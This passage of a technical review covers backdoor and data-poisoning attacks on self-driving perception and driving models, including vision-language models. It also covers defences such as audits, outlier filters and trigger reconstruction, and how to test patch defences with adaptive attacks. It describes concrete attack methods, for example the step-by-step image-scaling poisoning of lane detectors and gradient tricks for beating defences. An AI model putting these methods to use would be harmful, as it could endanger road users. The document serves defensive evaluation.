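An attacker can make the model worse at everything by swapping labels at random, but the carmaker will usually notice because accuracy on clean data falls. A targeted attack makes the model fail on one chosen kind of input, such as speed limit signs at roadworks. Average accuracy may hardly change, but measuring accuracy separately for each type of sign can expose the problem. A backdoor can leave both the average and the figures for each sign type unchanged.

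If an attacker plants a backdoor by mislabelling images that contain the trigger, anyone who compares an image with its label can see the mistake. A more careful attacker keeps the label correct and alters the image too subtly for a reviewer to notice.

### Backdoors in sign recognition and lane detection

In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a red heart drawn on a traffic sign in fluorescent ink as the backdoor trigger. The ink is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp shines on it, so the attacker can paint the sign in advance and choose when to activate the backdoor. The researchers trained separate models to ignore the marked sign, to read it as a stop sign, or to detect a stop sign on a blank board. They assumed the attacker controls the whole training process and offers the finished model on a public platform.

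The main physical test used 104 photographs of signs, with the camera and a 120-watt lamp 5 m away. The success rate dropped sharply when the camera was more than 20 m from the sign. At 30 mph, a car would capture only about seven images within that range before reaching its braking point. That could be just enough to make Apollo's tracker drop the sign, but probably not enough to affect a car that has already stored the sign in memory.

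*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses two traffic cones as the trigger, one upright and one lying beside it, at a set position near the lane boundary. Cones are common on roads, but the researchers did not find this arrangement in the traffic datasets they inspected. They assumed that a dishonest data seller or labelling firm inserts the poisoned data without knowing which kind of lane detector the carmaker will train.

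In one version, the attacker adds the cones to a few images and draws the lane boundary in the wrong direction. Just 20 poisoned images out of 3,626 were enough to turn the predicted direction by 16 to 25 degrees on average, depending on the detector. (The researchers measured the angle in the camera image, so the car would not necessarily turn by the same amount.)

The other version uses correct labels and exploits the way training software shrinks large photographs. Some shrinking functions read only part of the image. If a function reads 4 pixels from each block of 16, the other 12 have no effect on the result. The attack works as follows:

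1. The attacker takes a photograph of a right-hand bend with a correct label.
2. The attacker slightly alters the pixels that the shrinking function relies on. To a person, the photograph still shows a right-hand bend without cones.
3. The training software shrinks the photograph, and the result shows a left-hand bend with two cones.
4. The model learns from this small image and the original label that two cones on a left-hand bend mean "right".

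This version turned the predicted direction by 21 to 35 degrees on average. In a road test, a small unmanned vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one and hit the trees beside the road. Han and colleagues also used a full-size Apollo vehicle, but they give no success rate for either.

*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) points out that a fixed trigger often fails because a moving car's view of it keeps changing. Its attack accounts for these changes and can make lanes disappear, straighten, rotate or shift sideways. The attack's success rate was on average about 25 percentage points higher than that of the attacks it was compared with.

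### Backdoors in models that describe, predict or drive

A vision-language model answers in sentences, so the attacker has to plant an answer instead of a label. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) used an image editor to insert everyday objects into 3,000 road scenes, and a language model to rewrite the recommended action as sudden braking or acceleration. They trained the model on these scenes together with the unaltered originals. When trained without the originals, it gave the dangerous answer for nearly every image, which any test would have revealed. The model trained on both recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of real photographs of people holding a red balloon.

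Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to delay the model's answer rather than change it. Their trigger was a faint reflection, for example of a bus or a bird, and the poisoned answers began with a long irrelevant text. Even with a tenth of the images poisoned, the backdoor was unreliable. One model never produced the text for one combination of reflection and text, and the highest success rate in any combination was 46%.

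Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving via Graffiti and Cross-Lingual Triggers*, combined graffiti on a building with a question to the model in Chinese instead of English. The combination succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases, but these rates overstate the danger from the roadside, because someone painting graffiti cannot change the language in which a car's software questions its model. Averaged over three levels of poisoning, graffiti alone succeeded in 30% of cases on the smaller model and 12% on the larger one, while the Chinese question alone succeeded in 85% and 95%. Before averaging, all the success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the researchers may have used as few as 20 test cases.

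In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a video world model, which predicts the next few camera images so that a second model can plan a path. They inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four images of a clip and left the next four unchanged, so the world model learned that this rider disappears. When the rider appeared in a test, the world model predicted a clear road, and the second model usually planned a path forward.

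The developers trained the planning model on clean recordings, but it relied on the poisoned world model, whose parameters stayed fixed during that training. A carmaker that adds its own cleanly trained layers to a purchased model can keep a backdoor in the same way. Shuai and colleagues measured the paths the model planned from recorded images and did not test it steering a car.

The movement of other cars can trigger a backdoor, just as an object can. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the way several cars drive around the victim as the trigger. In one example, this makes the victim's car turn left suddenly. An inspector who searched the training images for strange patterns would see ordinary traffic.

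The next table compares the studies that give detailed figures. Except for lane detection, success means the share of triggered test images or clips in which the attack worked.

| Study | Share of training data poisoned | Success with the trigger | Performance without the trigger | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, signs | Attacker controls all training | 94% to 100% | mAP 0.14 points lower on average | Photographs of real signs |
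| Han and colleagues, lanes, wrong labels | 0.6% to 2.8% | Direction wrong by 16 to 26 degrees on average | Hardly any change | Two vehicles, no success rate |
| Ni and colleagues, driving advice | Attacker controls all training | 65% to 92% | Less than half a point lower on two benchmarks | Real photographs |
| Liu and colleagues, driving questions | 10% | 0% to 46% | Normal, according to the researchers | None |
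| Wang and colleagues, driving questions | 2.5% to 10% | 75% to 100% | Some scores higher, some lower | None |
| Shuai and colleagues, video prediction | 2.5% to 5% | 70% to 86%, against 12.5% for a clean model | No loss | None |

### Why good clean accuracy is no reassurance

For a model with a backdoor, the accuracy on a test set is

accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy without the trigger + q × accuracy with the trigger

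where q is the share of test images that contain it. If q is zero, the last term disappears, and the model could get every triggered image wrong without affecting the result. Even if one of 10,000 test images happened to contain the trigger, it would change accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

A model's performance on clean inputs can even improve after poisoning. In the study by Shuai and colleagues, the poisoned models scored better than the clean one on the usual measure of video realism. The models that Wang and colleagues poisoned gave answers that shared more words with the reference answers than before poisoning. Clean accuracy is still worth measuring because it can reveal general damage, but high clean accuracy is not evidence that a model has no backdoor.

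Tests with objects similar to a possible trigger are more useful. The poisoned world model also made the dangerous prediction and plan for 25% of riders in blue clothing and 31% of yellow bicycles. A tester who tried many kinds of rider might have noticed something wrong without knowing the exact trigger.

### Recorded origin and digital signatures

The first measure is a record of where each image came from, which car recorded it, who labelled it and what software altered it. If the carmaker finds poisoned images, it can remove everything from the same source and retrain. Artificial examples need a link to the originals they were made from, because they may be poisoned too.

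A digital signature protects the record and the files. The sender's software calculates a short code from the file and signs that code with a secret key. The recipient uses the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed since, even by a single pixel.

Digital signatures work well against somebody who alters files during upload or storage. If each car signed its video while recording, checking the signature would detect tampering, such as a delivery rider added to the video later. This works only if the signer is honest and nobody has stolen the key.

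A signature proves who supplied a file but doesn't prove that its contents are trustworthy. A labelling firm can sign its own false labels, and a camera can sign a genuine video of a scene that an attacker has staged. Yuan et al. and Ni et al. both assume that the attacker supplies the model, so the attacker's signature on a backdoored model would be valid.

### Label audits

In a label audit, reviewers compare a random sample of images with their labels. The chance of finding at least one poisoned image is

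1 − (1 − r × share poisoned)^(number checked)

where r is the probability that a reviewer recognises a poisoned image. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 250 of a million images and the reviewers recognise every one they see. A check of 1,000 images includes at least one poisoned image with a probability of 22%, and a check of 10,000 does so with a probability of 92%. If the reviewers recognise only 40% of poisoned images, the second figure falls to 63%. If they recognise none, even checking all million images achieves nothing.

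The larger check would include only two or three poisoned images on average and leave the rest in the dataset. An audit is therefore mainly an alarm, which tells the carmaker to examine a source more closely. (None of the vehicle studies in the table poisoned as little as 250 images in a million, so it is unclear whether that would be enough to plant a backdoor in a driving model.)

Records of where images came from make audits much more effective. If all 250 poisoned images came from one supplier that delivered 50,000, a random check of 1,000 of that supplier's images would have a 99% chance of including at least one poisoned image. A carmaker should therefore sample each supplier separately, and take larger samples from new ones.

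An audit depends on a person being able to see what is wrong. The poisoned lane images made by Han and colleagues could pass an audit because they were correctly labelled and looked normal at full size. Reviewers could catch them by checking the images after the training software has shrunk them. Han and colleagues consider this impractical for a labelling firm, which works with the original files, but a carmaker runs the training software itself and can save the shrunken images.

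Reviewers need to watch whole video clips. Each image in a poisoned clip from the *BadDreamer* study could look normal on its own, but a rider who vanishes between the fourth and fifth images should look suspicious. A second firm can label part of the data independently, which exposes false labels in that part unless both firms are dishonest or make the same mistake.

### Filtering outliers

Automatic filters look for images that a model processes differently from others with the same label. The developer trains a model on the suspect data and records the activations, which are the numbers that one of the model's last layers produces for each image. A normal speed limit sign and a stop sign falsely labelled "speed limit" may produce the same output but different activations.

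The method called spectral signatures finds the direction in which the activations of one class vary most. It gives each image a score:

score = (distance from the class average along that direction)²

The developer removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model. Suppose 950 genuine speed limit signs lie at −0.5 along this direction and 50 poisoned stop signs at 9.5, so the average is 0. The genuine signs score 0.25 and the poisoned ones about 90.

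This works only if the poison causes the greatest variation. Its contribution is

p × (1 − p) × (distance between the two groups)²

where p is the poisoned share of the class. With a distance of 10 and a share of 5%, the contribution is 4.75. If the difference between day and night images contributes 1, the filter finds the poison. With a share of 0.5%, the poison contributes only 0.5. The filter then picks out the difference between day and night, and may delete useful night images while leaving the poison in place. *SPECTRE*, a later method, uses statistics that are less sensitive to outliers to make a weak signal of this kind easier to detect.

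Activation clustering splits the images of each class into two groups according to their activations. An unusually small or compact group may contain poisoned images. In road data, it may also contain legitimate images of snow-covered signs, so someone has to inspect the images before deleting them.

Both methods assume that poisoned images can be distinguished from normal ones. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed that attackers can evade common outlier filters by planning for them. Their experiments attacked text classifiers and aimed to reduce overall accuracy, so the results do not show how often a backdoor in road images would escape detection. Both methods also sort images by class, but a lane detector has no classes.

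*SAGE* (2026) filters training data by its similarity to verified examples. A carmaker could build the verified set from scenes that its own staff recorded and labelled. The set would need to include night, snow and rare signs, since the filter might otherwise treat unusual but clean images as poisoned.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A carmaker that buys a finished model may have no training data to filter. It can instead search for a pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer for almost any image. Neural Cleanse does this for each class in turn:

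minimise over mask and pattern: average L(f((1 − mask) × image + mask × pattern), chosen class) + λ × size of mask

L is the error relative to the chosen class, f is the model, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. If the model has a backdoor for "speed limit", a small patch should be enough to make it classify any sign as a speed limit, while a much larger patch should be needed for other classes.

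The program then calculates how far each class lies from the rest:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median size)

Suppose the median pattern covers 100 pixels, the patterns' median distance from that size is 10 pixels, and the pattern for "speed limit" covers 25. The index is 75 / (1.48 × 10), or about 5, well above the usual alarm threshold of 2.

The method assumes a small fixed pattern and a limited number of classes. Han and colleagues did not test it on their lane detectors because there was no target class to search for. A trigger made of two cones at a particular place on the road does not fit the fixed-pattern assumption well, and the movement of other cars is not a pattern in a single image. A vision-language model has a practically unlimited number of possible answers. *RePAIR* (2026) addresses part of this gap by inverting backdoor attacks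 in semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on.

STRIP, a related check, can run in the car. It blends the camera image with several other pictures and compares the model's predictions. These should vary for a normal sign, but a strong trigger should keep producing the attacker's label. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, STRIP lowered the fluorescent trigger's success rate by only 2.9 percentage points on average. They suggest that the other pictures partly covered the trigger, so the predictions varied as they would for a normal sign. JPEG compression did not help, since the trigger, a glowing heart, is as coarse as a typical road patch.

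### Pruning and further training

The remaining measures are meant to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Fine-pruning removes the neurons that respond least to clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor depends on them, then trains the model a little more on clean data to restore its accuracy.

Han and colleagues tried removing neurons from their backdoored lane detectors. The backdoor still worked after they removed a few, and removing more made the detectors much worse on both clean and triggered images. The backdoor probably used neurons that the detectors also needed to find ordinary lanes.

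Further training on its own worked better in one test. Ni and colleagues further trained a backdoored vision-language model on up to 3,000 clean images from a car's rear camera. The attack's success rate generally fell as they used more images, and came close to zero with all 3,000. The trigger in this test was a football, and they did not report results for the balloon or the other objects.

Ni and colleagues argue that further training is impractical for companies relying on bought-in models, since it takes almost as much effort as the original training. Their objection seems too strong for a carmaker, which already has far more than 3,000 recorded images, but it applies to a fleet operator without access to the model's parameters. Further training also depends on having clean new data and being able to change the part of the model that contains the backdoor. If the developer keeps a poisoned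 image encoder fixed and trains only the layers after it, the backdoor may remain.

### Testing a defence with hidden triggers

A developer who knows the trigger can easily choose settings that remove it. A fair test needs two teams, one that plants backdoors and one that looks for them:

1. The first team trains a set of models, for example 20 clean ones and 20 with backdoors. It varies the triggers, the share of poisoned data and the type of label.
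2. It gives the models to the second team in random order, without revealing the triggers or how many models are clean.
3. The second team applies the defence, fixes its verdict on each model and returns any models it has tried to repair.
4. The first team reveals the answers. It measures the attack success rate and the clean accuracy of each model before and after the repair.

The test needs the clean models because a detector that raised an alarm for every model would find every backdoor. Suppose one in 100 models that a carmaker receives has a backdoor, and a detector finds 90% of backdoors but also raises an alarm for 10% of clean models. Only about one alarm in 12 would be genuine. The first team also has to try the triggers on the clean models, since some errors happen without a backdoor. In the study by Shuai and colleagues, the clean world model failed in 12.5% of cases with the trigger.

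A test on 20 backdoored models can expose a poor defence, but even if a detector finds all 20, the result shows with 95% confidence only that it finds at least 86% of backdoors like those in the test. If every trigger in the test was a small square, the result does not apply to triggers such as traffic cones or ultraviolet ink. The test should include each type of trigger that the threat model covers and, for models that process video, at least one that develops over several images.

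A carmaker can test its label audits in the same way. The first team inserts a known number of poisoned images into a batch, keeps a list so it can remove them later, and counts how many the reviewers recognise, which gives a measured value for r in the audit formula. The survey by Li and colleagues lists backdoors in planning and in interaction with people as well as in perception. A carmaker whose model also chooses the manoeuvre should therefore plant some triggers that change the car's chosen action but leave its description of the scene correct.

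## Testing a defence with an attacker who knows it

Most of the success rates for filters and for AdROD come from patches that researchers optimised against an undefended detector. Such a patch may fail on any other model, even one with no defence. Old patches may therefore fail on a defended model just because it differs from the original, and a patch designed for the new model might still succeed. A fair test needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.

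A tester can refute a claim of protection with one working attack, so the developer has to show that no attack works. Without a mathematical proof, the developer can only try seriously to break the defence and report how far the attempt got.

### Two rounds of broken defences

Most adaptive attacks follow gradients. A gradient measures how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed protection against white-box attackers.

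Seven of the nine defences got good results because they hid the model's gradients. Images that fooled the model still existed, but the usual search could no longer find them. Some of these defences contained a step such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. Others behaved randomly, so a gradient calculated for one run was wrong for the next. A third group passed the image through so many calculations that the gradient vanished or grew too large to use. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these defences completely and one partly, within the limits that each paper had set for the attacker.

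The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. The stronger one still classified 47% of small photographs correctly when the attacker could change each pixel value by about 8 steps out of 255. Its developers had already checked for hidden gradients, and the new attacks did not refute their claims.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences. Almost all had passed an adaptive test by their developers, but the researchers defeated all thirteen, cutting accuracy well below the published figures.

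Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to do this. Developers had often reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the developers, who accepted them in every case but one, where nobody replied.

Twelve of the thirteen defences protected image classifiers, mostly against small changes to every pixel, and one protected speech recognition. The accuracy figures are therefore little guide to how well defences work against patches on road signs. The testing mistakes are relevant to patches too, because attackers also use gradients to search for a patch.

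### How developers test defences for driving

Shen and colleagues surveyed research on automated driving from 2017 to 2021 and found an adaptive test in only three of eight papers on defences. One team applied existing attacks to its defence's own model. Another attacked the camera and lidar together to get past a defence that compares them. The third paper described attacks on the lidar shadow patterns that its defences relied on. All three papers reported that the defences held.

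There seems to be no similar count for 2025 and 2026. The table lists five defences from those years, two of them for person detectors.

| Defence | What it protects | Adaptive test by its developers |
|---|---|---|
| AdROD, by Wu and colleagues | Object detector in a car | Yes, with several levels of attacker knowledge |
| AD², by Sahu and colleagues | End-to-end driving model | No, they assumed an attacker unaware of it |
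| Comparison of exposures, by Domeke and colleagues | Camera image | No, they corrupted only the longest exposure |
| PBCAT, by Li and colleagues | Person detector | Yes, with attacks optimised on the trained detector |
| Repeated retraining, by Bayer and colleagues | Person detector | Yes, with new patches for each retrained detector |

Three of the five defences faced an adaptive attack, but five papers are too few to estimate how common such tests are. Sahu and colleagues also suggest that adaptive attacks may need too much computation to threaten a real-time system. That is reasonable for a signal that has to respond to every camera frame, but it does not apply to a printed patch, which the attacker can spend weeks computing beforehand.

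### The procedure

The developer first writes a claim that somebody else could refute. For a stop-sign detector, the claim might be, "If a printed patch covers up to 10% of the sign, the detector misses the sign in at most 20% of frames between 15 and 45 m, even if the attacker knows everything except the random numbers generated in the car." The developer then freezes every setting of the defence. If the test leads to changes, the tester must design a new attack for the changed version.

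The attack should target all parts of the defence at once. Suppose the car has a filter, an object detector and an alarm. The tester searches for a patch that minimises

loss = confidence in the stop sign after filtering + λ × alarm score

where λ sets how much weight the alarm gets. A patch counts as successful only if the detector misses the sign and the alarm stays silent. Testing the parts separately can make the combination look stronger than it is, because a single patch may defeat them all. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations of weak defences were not significantly harder to beat than their individual parts.

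If the defence is random, the tester averages the gradient over many random draws:

gradient ≈ (gradient for draw 1 + … + gradient for draw n) / n

One of the ICLR defences resized each image by a random amount and added a border of random width. Its developers attacked it using a small, fixed set of sizes and borders, and the classifier still got 32.8% of images right. They thought an attack on the full range was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over random draws from the full range, and accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier misread an image ten times out of ten.

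Steps that block gradients need a substitute. A filter that rounds values to the nearest 10 turns both 103 and 104 into 100, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. The tester runs the real filter on the way forward, but on the way back pretends that it left the image unchanged:

gradient of detector(filter(image)) ≈ gradient of the detector at the filtered image

Each step is then slightly wrong, but over many steps the search still finds a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues used this method against JPEG compression. Combined with averaging, it also reduced accuracy to zero for the strongest filter in the same paper, whose developers had reported over 60%.

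The next attacks do not use the defended model's gradients, so hiding those gradients does not stop them. The tester can make small changes to a patch, check the detector's score and keep the changes that help, or optimise the patch on a different model and rely on it transferring to the defended one. These attacks are usually less efficient than those that use gradients.

The tester then increases the number of search steps until more steps no longer help, and repeats the search from different starting points. One of the thirteen defences was an ensemble, a group of models that decide together. Its developers had trained the models to differ from each other, and had stopped the search after ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues kept the limit on pixel changes fixed and improved the search in stages.

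| Search, each row adding to the one above | Images the ensemble still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| The developers' own attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with the second attack | 0% |

The second kind of attack mattered because it searched differently, starting from a badly distorted image that already fooled the ensemble and moving back towards the original. The developers had also tried several attacks, but three of them were so similar that they tended to fail on the same images.

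The test also needs to increase the size of the attack, which for a patch means enlarging it until the success rate approaches 100%. A patch that covers the whole sign must be able to hide it, so if the attack still fails at that size, the attack itself is flawed.

When a tester tries several attacks, the result should count every image on which at least one of them fooled the model. If one attack works on images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another works on images 31 to 80, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image succeeds on 80%.

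Finally, the developer publishes the code and the trained model. Tramèr and colleagues could re-examine all thirteen defences because the developers had released their code or supplied it on request. A carmaker that wants to keep its code secret can give an independent laboratory access under a confidentiality agreement, but outsiders then have to trust the laboratory.

A developer can follow all these steps and still miss the attack that works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that there are probably completely ineffective defences that satisfy every item on its widely used checklist for such tests. In answer to the checklist's item on adaptive attacks, *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) lists two standard attacks and one designed for its own model. A reader would need to know how the third attack works and how long its search ran before giving that answer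 much weight.

### Signs of a weak test

A buyer can often recognise a weak test from the published results alone, because some patterns should not occur if the attack works properly.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
| One large step beats many small ones | The longer search has probably got stuck |
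| Random changes succeed where the gradient search fails | The gradients point in useless directions |
| A larger patch or pixel limit does not increase success | The attacker could still use the smaller change |
| Unlimited changes do not reach 100% | Enough change can make any image unrecognisable |
| More knowledge, search steps or computing power reduces success | The attacker could ignore the extra resources |

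One of the ICLR defences showed the first pattern. It replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, called a thermometer code, and combined this with adversarial training. The model kept 80% accuracy under its developers' own white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial images transferred from another model. A better white-box attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the thermometer code. The developers had trained the model against their own weak attack, so it had not learned to withstand a stronger one.

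Simple arithmetic is enough to check for the fifth pattern. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by up to 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier with ten equally common classes then gives the same answer for every image and is right about 10% of the time. One of the thirteen defences had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at that limit, so the attack used to test it must have been failing. At a much smaller limit, about 8 steps out of 255, its reported accuracy was 57%, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to less than 5%.

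Zheng and colleagues tested patch filters with adaptive attacks and found that PAD and DIFFender held up relatively well. They attribute this to PAD's complex segmentation model, whose gradients are hard to use, and to DIFFender's randomness. Hidden gradients also made the ICLR defences look strong, so both filters need tests with substitute gradients, averaging over more random runs, and gradient-free searches.

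The explanation for Jedi, the entropy filter, is more reassuring because a patch with lower entropy is a weaker attack whichever search method the attacker uses. But an attacker could still find a stronger low-entropy patch.

### AdROD's own adaptive test

AdROD creates new object detectors at random for each frame, and its developers tested it against attackers who knew different parts of it. Every attacker had the original detector. Some also had a collection of detectors that AdROD had generated earlier, the generator, or both. None knew the random numbers the car would draw.

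The attacker optimised each patch to hide a stop sign from the original detector and from a few generated ones, called surrogates. At every search step, the attacker assembled a set of two or ten surrogates and averaged the loss over all the models. Wu and colleagues then tested each finished patch on the undefended original detector and on the complete defence. The table shows the attack success rates per frame.

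| What the attacker has | Surrogates | Original detector | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector only | None | 72.8% | 19.5% |
| Also earlier generated detectors | 2 | 62.5% | 24.1% |
| Also earlier generated detectors | 10 | 32.6% | 18.4% |
| Also the generator | 2 | 62.1% | 25.7% |
| Also the generator | 10 | 22.2% | 15.3% |
| Everything except the random numbers | 2 | 62.8% | 24.5% |
| Everything except the random numbers | 10 | 23.4% | 16.9% |

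Knowledge of the generator raised the success rate from 19.5% to 25.7% with two surrogates, but with ten it fell to 15.3%, below the rate for an attacker who knew nothing about the defence. (The attacker with full knowledge did slightly worse than the one with the generator, 24.5% against 25.7%, but on 256 images that is a difference of about three and may be chance.)

Wu and colleagues conclude that AdROD's diversity makes the attack hard, because a single patch has to fool more models as the number of surrogates grows. Their best evidence comes from the patches made with two surrogates, which worked against the original detector, hiding the sign in 62.1% of frames, but got past AdROD in only 25.7%.

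The results with ten surrogates could also mean that the search stopped before it found a good patch. Ten surrogates per step should give a more accurate estimate of the average gradient than two. An attacker who has the generator can draw new detectors at each step, so even with two per step, a long search covers hundreds of them. The task is almost the same in both cases, and a search that worked properly should not do much worse with a more accurate estimate.

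The results on the original detector support the same conclusion. Success against it fell from 62.1% to 22.2%, even though the attacker had full access to it and included it in every search. This may be because the detector had less weight in the average. If all models are weighted equally, its share drops from a third with two surrogates to an eleventh with ten.

This weakness limits what the test can show about AdROD. Because AdROD keeps nearly every object that the original detector finds, a patch that fails against the original detector will almost always fail against AdROD too. With ten surrogates, the patch fails against AdROD in 85 of every 100 frames. About 78 of those failures occur because the patch already fails against the original detector, and only about seven are due to the generated detectors.

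Of the frames in which the patch fooled the original detector, AdROD also missed the sign in about 27% when the attacker had no surrogates, 41% with two and 69% with ten. The patches may have become better at beating the generated detectors and worse at beating the original one. But the frames in which they still fooled the original may also have been the easiest to attack, for example because the sign was small, so these percentages are not conclusive.

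The loss may also have been a poor measure of the attack's success. AdROD reports a sign if just one generated detector's score reaches the detection threshold of 0.3. If nine detectors give the sign a score of 0 and the tenth gives it 0.9, the average is only 0.09, but AdROD still reports the sign. If all ten give it 0.25, the average is higher, but AdROD misses the sign. An attacker should therefore try to reduce the highest score, not the average.

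Wu and colleagues also tried a second attack, aimed at AdROD's rule of keeping uncertain boxes on which the detectors disagree. They added a term to the loss that rewarded agreement between the surrogates, and tested six weights for it from 0.1 to 100. At all six weights, the attack was less successful against AdROD than it was without the term. The developers say that hiding the sign and making the detectors agree are conflicting aims. However, they used only two surrogates, and a patch that pushes every score close to zero already makes the detectors agree, so the extra term may only have interfered with the search.

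A further test could decide between the two explanations. The tester would start the ten-surrogate search from the finished two-surrogate patch, which succeeds in 25.7% of frames. The tester would keep the original detector's weight fixed and make the loss follow the highest score. The search would run until the loss stopped falling. The tester would then repeat it with other step sizes and starting points, before trying 50 surrogates and a gradient-free search. To check the attack itself, the tester would also enlarge the patch until it covered the whole sign.

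If success against AdROD then rose well above 25.7% at the original patch size, the first search was too weak. If several different searches levelled off near that figure, while larger patches raised success towards 100%, the developers' explanation would be much more convincing. Until somebody runs such a test, 25.7% should be treated as the best result an informed attacker has achieved in this experiment, not as an upper limit. The figure applies only to the continuous mode, because the separate images in the test cannot trigger the on-demand mode.

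### Attackers who do not know the defence

A carmaker may object that few real attackers will study its defence in such detail. Somebody who prints a patch from a research paper knows nothing about the software in a passing car, and a defence that stops this person has some value. An adaptive attack on AdROD also takes expertise, a copy of the generator and a lot of computing time. On this view, a carmaker that judges a defence by its worst result could reject a useful one.

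But an attacker can benefit from an adaptive attack without knowing which defence a car has. *Adversarial Example Defenses* found that images designed to beat one defence also worked against several others. Some defences fail even against attackers who don't know about them. Athalye and colleagues got past a method for detecting altered images with images made for the undefended classifier. They only had to make the classifier more confident in its wrong answer.

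An attacker with only partial knowledge can also defeat a defence. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) studies nine defences against attackers who adapt to a defence without full access to the model, a case that earlier studies had largely left out. Athalye and colleagues argue that a credible threat model should assume at least that the attacker knows the model's design and training method and can submit images to it. That assumption is reasonable for a car that anyone can buy, and suppliers and former employees may know much more.

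A defence is safer relying on secret random numbers than on a secret design. One leak of the design exposes every car that uses it, whereas AdROD draws new numbers for each frame. But the car needs a random number generator whose output nobody can predict, and the defence has to withstand an attacker who averages over the possible numbers.

A carmaker can take both kinds of attacker into account by measuring a success rate for each:

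overall success = share of informed attackers × their success rate + share of uninformed attackers × their success rate

Suppose a defence lets through 20% of attacks by people who don't know it and 90% by people who do. If one attack in ten comes from an informed attacker, 27% get through overall. If somebody publishes a tool that produces patches adapted to the defence, anyone with a printer can use it, and the overall rate could approach 90% with no change to the car. A robotaxi operator may be able to replace the model within days, but a private car that rarely receives updates could remain exposed for years. For such a car, it is safer to plan with the rate for informed attackers.

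## Testing on the road and in simulation, and reporting the result

A patch that hides a stop sign from an object detector does not always make the car pass the sign without stopping, and a defence that works with one camera may do worse with another. Testers therefore use several methods, from altered images to a complete car on a track.

### From altered images to a whole car

| Test | What it adds | What it can hide |
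|---|---|---|
| Attack added digitally to recorded images | Many attacks at low cost, with the same scenes for every defence | Printing errors, glare, blur and everything the car does next |
| Printed patch outdoors, filmed from a moving car | Real light, ink and lenses at real distances | The effect of the tracker, planner and brakes |
| Closed-loop simulation | The model's output controls the car, so a missed sign can lead to a missed stop | Differences between the simulator's images and real ones |
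| Whole vehicle on a closed track | The real camera, computer and brakes working together | Weather, roads and speeds that the team did not try |

A test on recorded images measures the path that an end-to-end driving model plans. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, altered camera images digitally. They counted an attack as successful if it caused a collision, took the car off the road or moved it too far from its lane. On daytime scenes, the attack succeeded against the vision-language model SimLingo in 87% of cases. In a test on recorded images, the car never follows the altered path, so the next image is the same whatever the model plans. On the road, the model might correct a small steering error in the next frame, or the error might grow until the car leaves its lane.

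Testing with a real car is expensive. Shen and colleagues put the price of an equipped research vehicle at about $250,000, and a team also needs a test site and protection against crashes. They recommend doing most tests in simulation and using real cars to check the simulator. In their check, they compared detection of an attacked stop sign on 20 real drives with detection in a similar simulated scene. The correlation averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80.

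They consider this good enough for security tests. However, a correlation of 0.75 means the simulated results account for only about 56% (0.75²) of the variation in the real ones. A high correlation also does not show that the rates agree. If a simulator put every detection rate 20 percentage points too high, the correlation would still be perfect.

### The same defence in two outdoor tests

In the outdoor trial by Wu and colleagues, a printed patch defeated AdROD's continuous mode in an average of 2.5% of frames and its on-demand mode in 5.8%.

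These averages cover the whole approach from 20 m away, including distances at which the patch did not work on the undefended detector either. Between 20 and 12 m, the camera could not pick up enough of the pattern for the patch to work. The patch worked best between 8 and 4 m, but its success rate fell to 46% in the last few metres because the researchers had rarely used such close views when they optimised it. Even when the average is low, the success rate can therefore be higher over the few metres that matter.

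AdROD did less well in a vehicle security challenge run by a third party. The car travelled at 20 km/h (12 mph), and its camera recorded 10 images a second. The camera's wide field of view made the sign look smaller, so the researchers designed two new patches for different image resolutions. They received the recordings after the drive. The table shows the attack success rates per frame.

| Patch | Undefended | AdROD, continuous | AdROD, on demand |
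|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for low resolution | 71.9% | 21.9% | 34.4% |
| Designed for high resolution | 75.9% | 31.0% | 34.5% |

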